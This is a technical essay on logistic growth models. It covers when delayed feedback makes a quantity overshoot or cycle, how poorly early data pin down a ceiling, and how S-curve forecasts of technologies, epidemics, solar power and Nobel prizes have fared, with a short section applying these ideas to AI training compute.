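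| Equation | Smooth approach | Damped oscillation | Lasting cycles | Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | any r | never | never | never |
| Beverton-Holt map | any R | never | never | never |
| Difference equation, r per step | r up to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2.570 | above 2.570 |
| May's exponential version, r per step | r up to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2.692 | above 2.692 |
| Delayed logistic | rf up to 0.368 | 0.368 to 1.571 | above 1.571 | never |

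The lower threshold of the delayed logistic, rf ≈ 0.37, has little practical importance. At rf = 0.5, each swing is only about 4% as large as the one before it, so at most a slight overshoot would be visible. At rf = 1, each swing is 47% as large as the one before it, and a quantity that starts far below its ceiling first peaks a little over 25% above it. A visible oscillation therefore requires rf to be closer to 1 than to 0.37, which means the quantity must be able to grow about 2.7-fold within one delay.

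The equation also assumes that the whole brake is delayed. But a rise in the price of a scarce resource, for example, could slow growth at once, even if other responses take years. Ruan considers a version in which part of the brake depends on the present level and the rest on the earlier one. If the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part, the ceiling is stable however long the delay. If a quarter of the brake is immediate, the threshold for lasting cycles rises from 1.571 to about 2.70.

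Constant losses also make oscillation less likely. Liz shows that if people remove a fixed share δ of a population per unit of time, the thresholds apply to (r − δ)f. The same algebra applies to a ceiling that rises exponentially. If K grows at a rate g, and the brake depends on the ratio L/K one delay ago, that ratio follows Liz's equation with g in place of δ. The quantity settles at a share 1 − g/r of its ceiling, and the thresholds apply to (r − g)f, so a faster-rising ceiling makes oscillation less likely.

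### When the ceiling itself fluctuates

Real ceilings are rarely constant. Van Geert reports that randomly changing r and K by about 10% at each step changes a growth curve little, but that near the ceiling a high growth rate makes L vary much more than K does. He gives no formula, but one can be derived with the same kind of calculation as before.

Let the ceiling in each step be K + k, where k is a random shift with an average of zero, independent from step to step. For small gaps, the difference equation becomes

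x′ = (1 − r)x + rk

Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, x and x′ have the same variance. So Var(L) = (1 − r)² Var(L) + r² Var(K), and therefore

Var(L) = Var(K) × r/(2 − r)

The correlation between one gap and the next is 1 − r.

| r per step | Variance of L relative to K | Standard deviation of L relative to K | Correlation of successive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | +0.5 |
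| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 3 | −0.8 |
| 1.95 | 39 | 6.2 | −0.95 |

At r = 1.8, a ceiling that varies by 5% makes the quantity vary by about 15%. The quantity would keep swinging for as long as the ceiling fluctuates, though it would settle under a constant ceiling. At Keren's fitted rates of 0.71 and 0.35 per step, the model instead smooths out the ceiling's fluctuations. The ordinary logistic always does this, because L follows a moving ceiling with a lag and never swings more widely than the ceiling does.

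Changes in the growth rate r matter far less than changes in the ceiling K. Near the ceiling, r multiplies a gap that is almost zero, so even a large change in r hardly moves the quantity.

One can test whether fast growth explains the oscillation by estimating r from the early growth, when the quantity multiplies by 1 + r per step, and then checking whether successive deviations from the later plateau have a correlation of 1 − r. The test is fairly demanding because the prediction comes from a different part of the data. A series with r = 1.8 should have a correlation of −0.8, whereas an ordinary logistic that follows a fluctuating ceiling should have a positive one.

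The number of readings needed to detect the oscillation depends on r. In a series of n independent readings, chance produces correlations between successive readings of around 1/√n. It therefore takes about seven readings to distinguish a correlation of −0.8 from zero at two standard errors, but about 45 for the correlation of −0.3 that r = 1.3 produces. The readings also have to be one step apart, and a running maximum can't show the oscillation because it removes every fall.

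Errors in measuring L also pull the correlation towards zero. If half the variance on the plateau is measurement error, a correlation of −0.8 becomes −0.4. Successive shifts in the ceiling may also be correlated, as they would be if good and bad years came in runs. If that correlation is 0.5, the prediction for r = 1.8 changes from −0.8 to −0.5, and the variance of L is about 4 times that of K instead of 9.

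To show that a quantity oscillates around its plateau, its deviations from the plateau have to alternate between positive and negative. A zigzag line is not enough, because readings that scatter independently around a constant level also produce one. The reading after an unusually low one is likely to be higher, so a rise tends to follow a fall, and successive changes correlate at −0.5 without any oscillation.

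### Flies, children and industries

The clearest oscillations come from laboratory insect populations. Ruan describes an experiment in which the entomologist A. J. Nicholson recorded a population of Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years. Their numbers rose and fell in a regular cycle of 35 to 40 days. The delay here is the time a larva takes to become an adult, which researchers can measure separately from the population.

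The delayed logistic matches the blowfly cycles only moderately well. A 40-day cycle implies a delay of about 9 days in that model, but the actual delay is about 15. In 1980 Gurney and colleagues reproduced the cycles with a 15-day delay, using a model in which the number of new adults depends on the number of adults one delay earlier, while deaths depend on the present number. Taylor and Sokal's model of laboratory houseflies, with a five-day delay between egg and adult, also oscillates in simulations.

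The blowflies show that delayed feedback does cause real populations to cycle. They also show that a delay estimated by fitting a curve can be far from the true delay, even when the model has the right kind of mechanism. Fitted delays therefore call for caution when nobody can observe the delay directly, as with Keren's vocabulary.

The evidence for children is much thinner. Van Geert expected fast, early learning, such as learning what words mean, to overshoot and then settle. He based this partly on a calculation of how efficiently a skill reaches its ceiling. Over 20 steps, starting from a tenth of the ceiling, the most efficient growth rates were about 1.5 and 1.86, both in the range that produces damped oscillation. However, this result depends on his choice to give equal weight to the penalties for growing fast and for being away from the ceiling. He described the idea that evolution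 might have favoured such efficient learning as mere speculation.

Keren's record does not support the expectation that fast growth causes oscillation. Both of her fitted rates are below 1, and her cumulative counts could not show an overshoot anyway. Counting the words a child uses each week would be a better test, since this number can go down. Chaos is even harder to establish. According to a chapter on the Santa Fe Institute's site, researchers have long tried to demonstrate it in psychophysiological measurements, with little success.

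Modis (1992), in *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth*, puts the logistic curve into a discrete form and uses it to connect early precursors, a steep initial rise and instability at the top. He claims that the behavior the equations predict occurs in industry, and gives examples in which logistic growth alternates with periods of chaotic fluctuation.

Far below the ceiling, the difference equation used here multiplies the quantity by 1 + r at each step, which gives smooth growth, so it does not explain the early fluctuations. Modis agrees that the usual derivation of chaos explains only the instability at the top. His method may connect the early fluctuations to the instability at the top, but a simpler explanation of an erratic start is that a handful of orders makes a large difference when an industry sells few units. Recessions or price changes could also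 make the data near the top irregular. Distinguishing these causes from chaos would require an estimate of the growth per delay, or a test such as the one for correlated deviations.

Cesare Marchetti, a physicist who applied logistic curves to technologies and markets, thought oscillations had little chance to appear. In *The Future*, Marchetti (1991) says he had analysed about a thousand cases and could describe all of them with logistic curves, including sets of competing curves. He attributed this to societies innovating so much that there is "no time for oscillatory states to be established". A newcomer usually arrives before the older technology has filled its niche.

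This objection is reasonable because a quantity can oscillate around its ceiling only if it reaches that ceiling and remains subject to it. In the delayed logistic, a full swing takes about four delays or more. If a new technology replaces the old limit before then, the quantity might overshoot once at most. Marchetti also describes early market shares, those below 1%, as fairly erratic, without invoking chaos to explain them.

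But his thousand cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of his best examples are cumulative counts, such as the number of cities that had opened an underground railway or the number of Gothic cathedrals begun, which cannot fall. A market share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far it could overshoot. His count of mainframe computers in Japan was still below its fitted ceiling. Such data would follow smooth curves even if some of the processes behind them tended to oscillate.

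Slow growth is another reason Marchetti's data are smooth. He says a new energy source takes around a century to rise from 1% to 50% of the world market, which on a logistic curve corresponds to an r of about 4.6% a year. At that rate, the delayed logistic would need a delay of more than 8 years to oscillate at all, about 22 years to oscillate visibly, and more than 34 years to produce lasting cycles. In *Chaos in Nonlinear Dynamics and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1982), Keepin studied the model that Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic used for such markets and found that only "highly unrealistic parameter values" make it chaotic.

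### What the thresholds imply for training compute

Training compute can grow much faster than the use of a fuel. If it grows fivefold a year, its continuous growth rate is ln 5, or about 1.61 a year, and dividing each threshold by this rate gives the delay needed to reach it. For growth in steps, the delay is the time compute takes to grow by a factor of 2, 3 or 3.57.

| Behaviour | Delay in the delayed logistic | Delay in the difference equation |
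|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillation | above 0.23 years | above 0.43 years |
| Lasting cycles | above 0.98 years | above 0.68 years |
| Chaos | never | above 0.79 years |

With a feedback delay of about seven and a half months (rf = 1), the delayed logistic first peaks a little over a quarter above the ceiling. If companies need several months to a year to turn a spending decision into a working computing cluster, the delay is long enough to matter. But a nine-month delay produces a damped oscillation in one equation and lasting cycles in the other, and nobody has shown that either equation describes training compute.

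The calculation assumes that compute grows in proportion to its own level, that one fixed ceiling limits it, and that companies respond only to how far compute was below that ceiling one delay earlier. Companies may instead look ahead and slow down before they reach a limit, which would shorten or remove the effective delay. Higher prices for chips or electricity could also restrain them immediately, and if this immediate effect is at least as strong as the delayed one, there are no lasting cycles. It is also unclear what an overshoot would look like physically, since companies do not dismantle a cluster merely because they built too much, and may just order less.

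The fixed ceiling may be the least realistic assumption. If the ceiling instead doubles every year, while compute far below it grows fivefold a year, the thresholds apply to r − g, which is about 0.92 a year. The delay needed for damped oscillation then rises to about 0.40 years, and the delay needed for lasting cycles rises to about 1.7 years. Compute eventually doubles every year too, at about 57% of its ceiling.

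Compute can oscillate around this path, with damping, without ever falling. With a delay of about 13 months, growth would slow from fivefold a year to about 1.55-fold, then speed up and approach a steady doubling each year. The delay would make the slowest period temporary, and anyone who extrapolated from that period would underestimate later growth.

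## How early can data reveal where the ceiling is?

Forecasters usually want to know the ceiling while the quantity is still growing. Early readings give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate r but a poor estimate of the ceiling K. K usually can't be estimated well until around the midpoint of the curve or later. How much later depends on the number of readings, the size of their errors and, above all, whether the growth is logistic.

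### Which misses count

To fit a logistic curve, a computer program adjusts K, r and the starting level L₀ until the curve passes as close to the readings as possible. The forecaster has to define "close". The most common definition is least squares, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − L(tᵢ))²

where yᵢ is the reading at time tᵢ and L(tᵢ) is the height of the curve at that time. On this raw scale, large readings dominate. If a series climbs from 0.1 to 2, a 10% miss on the last reading adds 400 times as much to the sum as a 10% miss on the first. If one takes logarithms of the readings and the curve before subtracting, equal percentage misses count equally.

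Maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the errors and picks the curve that makes the observed data most probable. Browning and Simpson (2023), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, point out that this is the same as least squares when the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant spread. If the errors are instead proportional to the level, maximum likelihood is close to least squares on a log scale. The choice of scale is therefore an assumption about the errors. For example, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted Spain's COVID-19 cases on a log scale because a linear scale would have given later days too much weight.

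Fitting the curve on the raw scale rather than the log scale can greatly change the estimated ceiling, K. Most of the information about K is in the last readings, where growth has begun to slow. A raw-scale fit relies on these but makes little use of the early readings, which help determine the growth rate, r. A log-scale fit uses both, but a few unreliable early readings can then distort r and, through it, K.

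Modis recommends a chi-square fit, which squares the gap between the curve and each data point, then divides it by the square of that point's uncertainty. He admits that forecasters can usually only guess these uncertainties. The number of Nobel laureates is known exactly, but the absence of prizes during the Second World War is a large departure from the trend, so forecasters have to treat it as an error. When he updated his curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that some of the old data had changed by up to 80%.

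### Nine readings and many ceilings

Suppose a forecaster reads the logistic curve tabulated earlier (r = 0.08, K = 10, L₀ = 0.1) every 5 units of time up to time 40, when the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling. The readings are 0.100, 0.148, 0.220, 0.324, 0.476, 0.695, 1.00, 1.42 and 1.99. They happen to be exact, but the forecaster knows only that each has a standard error of 10%.

She can now assume a ceiling K, find the r and L₀ that fit best on the log scale, and record how much worse that fit is than the best fit overall. Repeating this for many ceilings gives the profile likelihood of K. The last column of the table shows the drop in log-likelihood, which is the sum of squared log misses divided by 2 × 0.1².

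| Assumed ceiling | Best r | Largest miss | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.093 | 15% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 6% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 4% | 0.2 |
| None (exponential) | 0.075 | 5% | 0.3 |

An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every value whose drop is less than 1.92. Here it includes every ceiling above about 3.1, as well as the possibility that there is no ceiling. On a graph, the profile climbs steeply, peaks at 10, then sinks very slightly and stays flat however far one extends it. Browning and Simpson call such a parameter "one-sided identifiable", because the data give it a lower limit but no upper one.

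The fitted growth rates differ by only about a quarter, but by time 85 the fit with a ceiling of 3 has levelled off at almost 3, while the exponential has reached 61. The true curve is at 9.0 at that point.

The logistic formula explains why. The derivatives in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* imply that raising the ceiling K by 1%, with r and L₀ unchanged, raises L by (L/K)(1 − e^(−rt))%. At a fifth of the ceiling, this is less than 0.2%, and small changes in r and L₀ can offset most of that increase.

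Many programs would report a symmetric margin of error calculated from the curvature at the peak, which would hide the problem. In this example that gives a ceiling of 10 ± 25 at 95% confidence, a range that includes negative ceilings but excludes 100, even though a ceiling of 100 fits the data almost perfectly. Cole (2017) warns that when the likelihood is completely flat in some direction, software may still report definite but incorrect standard errors. To detect this, she suggests starting the fit from several different values and looking at the profile.

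These nine readings could rule out an exponential only if their errors were below 4%. About 60 readings with 10% errors, spread over the same period, would also be enough. Extending the record is much more efficient, because four more readings, up to time 60, take it just past the curve's midpoint and increase the exponential's drop in log-likelihood from 0.3 to 7.5.

Browning and Simpson found the same with simulated data on tumour spheroids, which are small balls of tumour cells grown in a laboratory. Using readings over 21 days with a standard error of 20 micrometres, they could put both a lower and an upper limit on the final radius in a logistic model. They then simulated 22 readings from the first five days, with a standard error of 2 micrometres. Despite the greater precision, they could conclude from the logistic fit only that the final radius was larger than the sizes already observed.

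A Bayesian fit combines the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution for K chosen before seeing the data. This always yields a definite answer, but with early data the prior largely determines it. If the forecaster considers all ceilings between 2 and 100 equally likely beforehand, the nine readings give a median estimate of about 50. If she extends the range to 1,000, the median rises to about 500. If she considers all values of 1/K between 0 and 0.5 equally likely, the median is 7 or 8. A prior is useful if it contains real information, such as the size of a market, but even a supposedly neutral one can strongly affect the estimate.

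### What half a curve is worth

The best-known attempt to measure the uncertainty in a fitted ceiling is *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994). Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data by chi-square and compiled tables showing how the error in the ceiling, K, depends on the error in each reading and the length of the record. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% with 90% confidence.

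Modis later put the number of fits at 40,000 and gave the same 20% margin with 95% confidence. The discrepancy is not very important, since a 20% margin at 90% confidence corresponds to 24% at 95% if the errors in K follow a bell curve.

More seriously, the rule leaves out the number of readings. The next table extends the earlier example, still with one reading every 5 units of time and 10% errors, and shows the approximate standard error of K.

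| Share of ceiling reached | Readings | Standard error of K |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 125% |
| 36% | 11 | 50% |
| 55% | 13 | 24% |
| 73% | 15 | 13% |
| 90% | 18 | 7% |

With 13 readings that cover just over half the curve, the 95% interval for K still runs from about 7 to 19. Narrowing it to ±20% would take about 70 readings over the same stretch, so the rule of thumb may be much too optimistic for a short record. But precision does improve quickly around the midpoint, as the table shows.

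Such calculations also assume that the errors are independent and that the forecaster knows their size. A recession that lowers five annual readings in a row makes their errors correlated, so the five readings contain much less information than five independent ones.

Above all, the margins are valid only if the process is logistic. Debecker and Modis tested how well fitting an S-curve recovers the ceiling of another S-curve of the same form, so their margins exclude the risk of choosing the wrong form. They also exclude the risk that the ceiling moves. Modis says a forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. A nuclear war would therefore excuse a failed forecast, but a competitor's launch of a powerful new product would not if such launches were common in that period.

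Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show how much depends on the form of the curve. Three perfect readings are enough to determine a logistic curve, because its brake acts from the start and gets stronger in a known way. They compare this with growth that has no brake until it reaches half its ceiling:

dL/dt = rL × min(1, 2 − 2L/K)

Below half the ceiling K, even perfect measurements contain no information about K, as with the most abrupt Richards curves. One argument is that fitting a logistic curve in such a case produces only "spurious certainty".

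They also describe how a limit on growth can appear late. The first people to adopt a technology may behave differently from the majority. If so, early sales don't indicate when the majority will stop buying.

Allowing for other curve shapes makes the uncertainty estimate more realistic but also larger. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* (Simpson et al., 2022) used profile likelihoods to compare three curves on data about the regrowth of hard coral. The data were sufficient to determine the parameters of the logistic curve, but not those of the Gompertz and Richards curves. A less flexible curve is easier to determine because it allows fewer possibilities, so this result does not show that the logistic is the right curve for coral.

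Simpson and colleagues also show that an estimate can change a lot when an analyst assumes away uncertainty. With the Gompertz curve, they estimated the time scale of coral regrowth at 625 days when they inferred the initial amount of coral from the data. The more standard approach, which ignores uncertainty about the initial amount, gave 1,429 days.

### Do fitted ceilings come out too low?

Modis claims that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, and that errors in the data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". That fit usually gives heavy weight to recent readings.

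For truly logistic growth, the nine-reading example gives no evidence of a general bias towards low ceilings. If one adds random 10% errors to the readings many times and fits each set on the log scale, about half of the fits should have a ceiling that is too low. About 28% have a ceiling that is too high, and about 22% have no ceiling because the readings happen to bend upwards on the log scale. If forecasters discard the fits without a ceiling as failures, 64% of the remaining fits have a ceiling that is too low. Discarding these fits can therefore produce the bias that Modis describes on its own.

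The shape of the curve can also produce a bias, in either direction. Suppose growth follows a Gompertz curve with ceiling K, and a forecaster fits a logistic that matches its present level, its present growth rate and how fast the proportional growth rate is falling. Setting these equal gives the logistic a ceiling of

K′ = L(1 + ln(K/L))

When a logistic is matched to a Gompertz curve, its ceiling is always below the true ceiling, K. It is 33% of K when the quantity has reached a tenth of K, and 74% at the inflection point. A Richards curve with ν = 2 slows more abruptly than a logistic, so the matching logistic's ceiling is too high. It is 2.6 times the true ceiling when the quantity has reached a fifth of that ceiling, and 1.25 times at half. Fitted ceilings are therefore too low if growth slows more gradually than a logistic allows, and too high if it slows more abruptly.

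Early fits to epidemic data mostly put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion spreading from person to person and repeatedly fitted logistic curves as the outbreak grew. Until the real inflection point, around time 20, the fitted inflection point tended to lie close to the date of the forecast. Someone using these fits would have repeatedly concluded that the outbreak was about halfway to its final size.

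Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, treat estimates from logistic-type models as lower bounds for the same reason. They say the ordinary logistic usually gives the lowest estimate, partly because it cannot represent an epidemic that dies down slowly. In *Prediction of number of cases expected and estimation of the final size* (2020), a logistic fit to data up to 24 March 2020 put the final size of India's epidemic at about 111,000 cases. India went on to record more than 40 million, but most of those came in later waves, so the fitting method does not explain all of the error.

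A forecast that ignores the ceiling can be much further off than one that underestimates it. In *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data* (2020), an exponential fitted to Portugal's first ten days of data predicted 34 million cases, more than three times the country's population. A Gompertz curve predicted 18,953, about 20% below the 23,683 cases observed in the study.

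Modis's remedy of keeping the highest fit makes sense if growth slows gradually. On a Gompertz curve, the matching logistic's ceiling K′ rises towards the true ceiling as the quantity grows, so later estimates are both higher and more accurate. If growth slows abruptly, K′ starts too high and falls towards the true ceiling, so the highest estimate is the least accurate. If the only problem is random error, the highest of several estimates will be too high more often than not.

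*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, repeats the advice to try different weights. The only result Modis reports is his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates, which was 18% too low ten years later despite the correction. He notes that this was within the expected error, but a single forecast can't show whether the correction works.

### Spain's first wave of COVID-19

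Castro and colleagues studied the similar problem of whether one can predict the peak of an epidemic while cases are still rising. They modelled the number of active cases, which rises to a peak and then falls instead of levelling off at a ceiling. In their model, people who can still catch the virus enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infected people pass on the virus at a rate β and recover or die at a rate λ.

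At first, cases grow at a rate of β − λ. Once the lockdown has taken full effect, a share p/(p + q) of the people who can still catch the virus are outside it, and the growth rate becomes

βp/(p + q) − λ

Cases eventually fall if the growth rate under lockdown is negative, and keep growing exponentially but more slowly if it is positive. Either way, the curve of cases bends downwards on a log scale while the lockdown takes effect, so the bend is not evidence that a peak is coming.

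They fitted this model to Spain's daily active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The fit gave only a 26% probability that cases would peak under the existing measures, and its 95% interval included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the forecast was wrong.

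They then repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, using β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and λ = 0.021 per day. With these values, cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually about once a month. About 10% of the people who can still catch the virus remain outside lockdown, and cases would fall only if this share were below 5%. A fit to the growth phase alone still allowed a wide range of futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control.

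Castro and colleagues conclude that better data would not solve the problem. This may be too strong, since perfect data from a correctly specified model should in principle determine its few parameters. Some of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from their fit, which allows for errors of unknown size and uses an approximate formula. But forecasters also have to allow for errors and rely on approximate models.

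More data did not always narrow the forecast, and the rest of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. A fit to data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, left about three months of uncertainty about when active cases would fall below 1,000. Actual cases departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

The lockdown model at least allows for growth that slows without stopping, but, as Castro and colleagues point out, logistic and Gompertz curves do not. A forecaster who fitted one of them to Spain's bending curve in March 2020 would have assumed that the epidemic was approaching a limit, and the margin of error around that limit would not have included the possibility that there was none.

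## How well have S-curves forecast technologies?

Forecasters publish fitted S-curves much more often than they check them. By 2007 Modis had made between 15,000 and 20,000 fits. He says that later data overturned some forecasts based on excellent fits, but he doesn't say how many. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from a few comparisons on held-out data and from single forecasts that someone later checked. It favours simple curves over flexible ones, and in several cases forecasters expected fast growth to end sooner than it did.

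### Adoption, substitution and performance

A forecaster who knows the ceiling has a much easier task, and whether she can know it depends on what she is plotting.

| Quantity | Example | What limits it | Can one know the ceiling in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Households with cable television | Number of possible users | Only an upper bound |
| Substitution | Share of steel made by a new process | The whole market | Yes, 100%, if the old technology disappears |
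| Performance | Speed of the fastest aircraft | Physics, cost and demand | Rarely |

Adoption is the intermediate case, with a known upper limit but an uncertain saturation level. In a country with 20 million households, a household service cannot have more than 20 million subscribers, but it may stop at 8 million. Meade's *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* compares a fixed saturation level for British business telephones with levels that change with outside conditions.

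Among AI measures, a benchmark score resembles a market share in having a known ceiling, whereas METR's time horizon is a measure of performance.

### The Fisher-Pry model

In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry published a model of how one technology replaces another. It assumes that once the new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it goes on to take all of it along a logistic curve. With F for its share,

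ln(F/(1 − F)) = a(t − tₘ)

This is the logit transform with the ceiling set at 100%. Only the slope a and the midpoint tₘ remain unknown, so two readings determine the curve.

Suppose a new process makes 5% of a country's steel in one year and 10% three years later. The odds F/(1 − F) have risen from 0.053 to 0.111, or 2.11-fold, so a is ln(2.11)/3, about 0.25 a year. To reach half the market, the odds must grow ninefold, which at that rate takes 8.8 years after the second measurement. Reaching 90% takes 17.6 years from the same point.

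Small measurement errors this early can change the forecast a great deal. Reaching half the market would take about 16 years from the second reading if the true shares were 6% and 9%, but about 6 years if they were 4% and 11%.

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes Fisher-Pry and Gompertz analysis as ways to predict when a product is nearing maturity and likely to be replaced. But early data cannot test the assumption that the new technology will completely replace the old one, and a third may arrive before it does. Meade gives the example of Austria, which had three generations of mobile network between 1984 and 1995. A forecast that the second generation would take the whole market would have left out the third.

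### Diffusion interrupted by recession or war

In *Complexity in discrete innovation systems*, Hirooka applied the Fisher-Pry plot to the adoption of 17 products, mostly in Japan, including plastics, steel, cars and household appliances. The ceiling is the size of the mature market, which the analyst has to estimate. The slopes range from 0.23 a year for polyvinyl chloride to 0.94 for word processors. Ethylene has a slope of 0.39, so it took ln(81)/0.39, or 11.3 years, to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

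Recessions and wars pushed demand well below these lines. Hirooka reports that diffusion later resumed at the same slope. He concludes that economic turbulence interrupts each product's diffusion but doesn't change its intrinsic rate.

If he is right, an interruption causes a lasting delay. A product with ethylene's slope that has reached 30% of its market would normally reach 50% in 2.2 years. If a recession holds it at 30% for two years and it then resumes at the old slope, it reaches 50% after 4.2 years and stays two years late. To catch up, it would need a steeper slope for a while. A forecaster who mistook the two flat years for saturation would put the ceiling at 30% of its true level.

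This is direct evidence, from more than one industry, that plateaus in adoption can be transient. However, Hirooka calculated the slopes after excluding the delays, which gives an analyst some freedom to drop years that do not fit the curve, although the dates of recessions and wars do not depend on a product's sales. His table also gives only one slope per product, so it cannot show how closely the slopes before and after an interruption agree.

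The finding also concerns interruptions with a known outside cause. A forecaster has this reason to expect growth to resume if it stops during a recession, but not if it stops during a boom.

### Which curves forecast best?

In the most systematic comparison, *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted 17 growth models to 20 years of data from each of 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries, then checked the forecasts against the following 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the "local logistic" did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic. The local logistic starts its forecast from the latest reading instead of from the fitted curve.

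An elaborate model can fit the first 20 years more closely, but partly by fitting noise that does not recur in the next ten. Meade later summed up his further work with Islam, from 1998, by saying that the model that fits best does not necessarily forecast best. He counts 29 models in the literature and says no single one is best.

They proposed judging a model by its stability as well as its fit. They checked how well it had predicted each successive reading, kept the models that did well on both counts, and combined their forecasts. Meade illustrates this with cable television in the United States. When a series is short, he also recommends pooling data from several countries, or using the spread of an earlier technology, such as the fax machine, to forecast a later one, such as the mobile phone. Both methods add information about the ceiling that the short series lacks.

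Forecasts made before the inflection point are still highly uncertain. Meade lists this as a weakness of all these models, and Sandberg and colleagues found the same. Telephone ownership is also a favourable case, because it grows slowly and 20 years of data may cover a large part of the curve. A ranking of models does not show that even the best ones were accurate enough to act on.

### Solar power and birth rates

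Some of the best-known failures came from people who expected a trend to flatten and were wrong for years in a row. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how solar and wind equipment will be replaced, notes that scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA) consistently underestimated the exponential growth of solar capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay, describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that sets successive IEA projections beside the actual figures. In edition after edition, the projections had yearly additions levelling off or even dipping, and in year after year the additions kept growing. (The essay attributes them to a "World Energy Organization". WEO is the *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's annual report.)

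The projections are for additions, the capacity installed each year, which is the slope of the capacity curve. If capacity follows a logistic curve, a forecast that additions will stop growing implies that solar power has just reached its inflection point, with about half of its final capacity already built. Repeating the projection every year moves the inflection point a year later and raises the implied ceiling.

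Such errors grow quickly. If additions rise by 25% a year, a forecast that keeps them constant is too low by a factor of three after five years and misses about half of the capacity added over that period.

But these errors are not direct evidence against curve fitting, because the IEA based its scenarios on assumed policies, not on a logistic curve fitted to past installations. The errors do show that a plausible expectation of levelling off can be wrong many times in a row, whatever method produced it.

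Astral Codex Ten gives United Nations projections of birth rates as a parallel case. In countries where birth rates were falling, the UN repeatedly projected that the fall would slow, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. Here the S-curve is upside down and the limit is a floor. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, but that does little to predict where a country's rate will settle. South Korea's rate may recently have stopped falling, while Colombia's and Chile's have not.

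Both examples come from an essay written to collect misidentified sigmoids, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. A country whose birth rate flattened when the UN said it would is unlikely to be included. According to the essay, all these trends must flatten eventually, but the forecasts got the timing wrong.

*Beyond 2050* models solar and wind capacity with a logistic curve, taking the future levels from published scenarios instead of estimating them from early data. It assumes that capacity will eventually saturate but avoids the question of when, and argues that the date does not affect the dynamics it studies. For solar power, it considers even the IEA's net-zero scenario possibly conservative, given the agency's record.

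In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found a recurring pattern in individual countries of long, fairly steady growth with occasional pulses of faster growth, which a single logistic curve cannot reproduce. Their model, PROLONG, uses this pattern and the experience of early adopters to project a range of outcomes with probabilities.

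In the central projections by Jakhmola and colleagues, wind and solar power grow faster than in the more cautious scenarios based on current policies. The ambitious pledge governments made at the COP28 climate summit, to triple renewable capacity by 2030, falls near the 95th percentile of their projections. Meeting it would require growth in the major economies to speed up by a factor of 1.4 to 3 for wind and 2 to 5 for solar. "It's long been a joke how bad technology forecasts are," Jewell says in *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, a press release from her university, Chalmers. By 2030, these projections can be checked against actual growth.

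### American Nobel laureates

Modis fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987. The fit was excellent, and it implied that Americans would win fewer prizes in future. This is one of the few logistic forecasts that its author, its critics and later researchers have all discussed, though it is not about a technology.

According to *Statistical Framework* (2024), the curve predicted about 235 American prizes by the end of 2002, but the actual number was 270. The forecast was therefore 13% too low, whereas Modis says it was 18% too low after ten years. The two figures may be based on different dates or ways of counting.

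Either percentage makes the forecast look better than it was, because the forecast total of 235 includes the prizes Americans had already won by 1987. If the count by 1987 was 170, for example, the forecast allowed for 65 new prizes and there were 100. The error in the part that Modis had to predict would be 35%.

Modis's critics took the miss as a failure of the method (Golden and Zantek 2004, *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*). Modis replied that he had "simply been unlucky", since 18% was within the expected error at 95% confidence. If that margin was the ±20% he gives for data covering half a curve, a miss of 18% or more in either direction should happen about one time in thirteen, so bad luck is a possible explanation. But the same margin around 235 runs from 188 to 282, which is too wide to give much indication of whether American success was fading.

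A more serious problem is the choice of a cumulative count. Modis himself advises fitting cumulative data only when the thing being counted is transient, like the sales of one product. In his example, an S-curve fitted to Microsoft's quarterly revenue implies that revenue will level off, while one fitted to its cumulative revenue implies that revenue will eventually fall to nothing. A ceiling on the cumulative number of American laureates similarly implies that Americans will one day stop winning Nobel prizes, which there was no obvious reason to expect.

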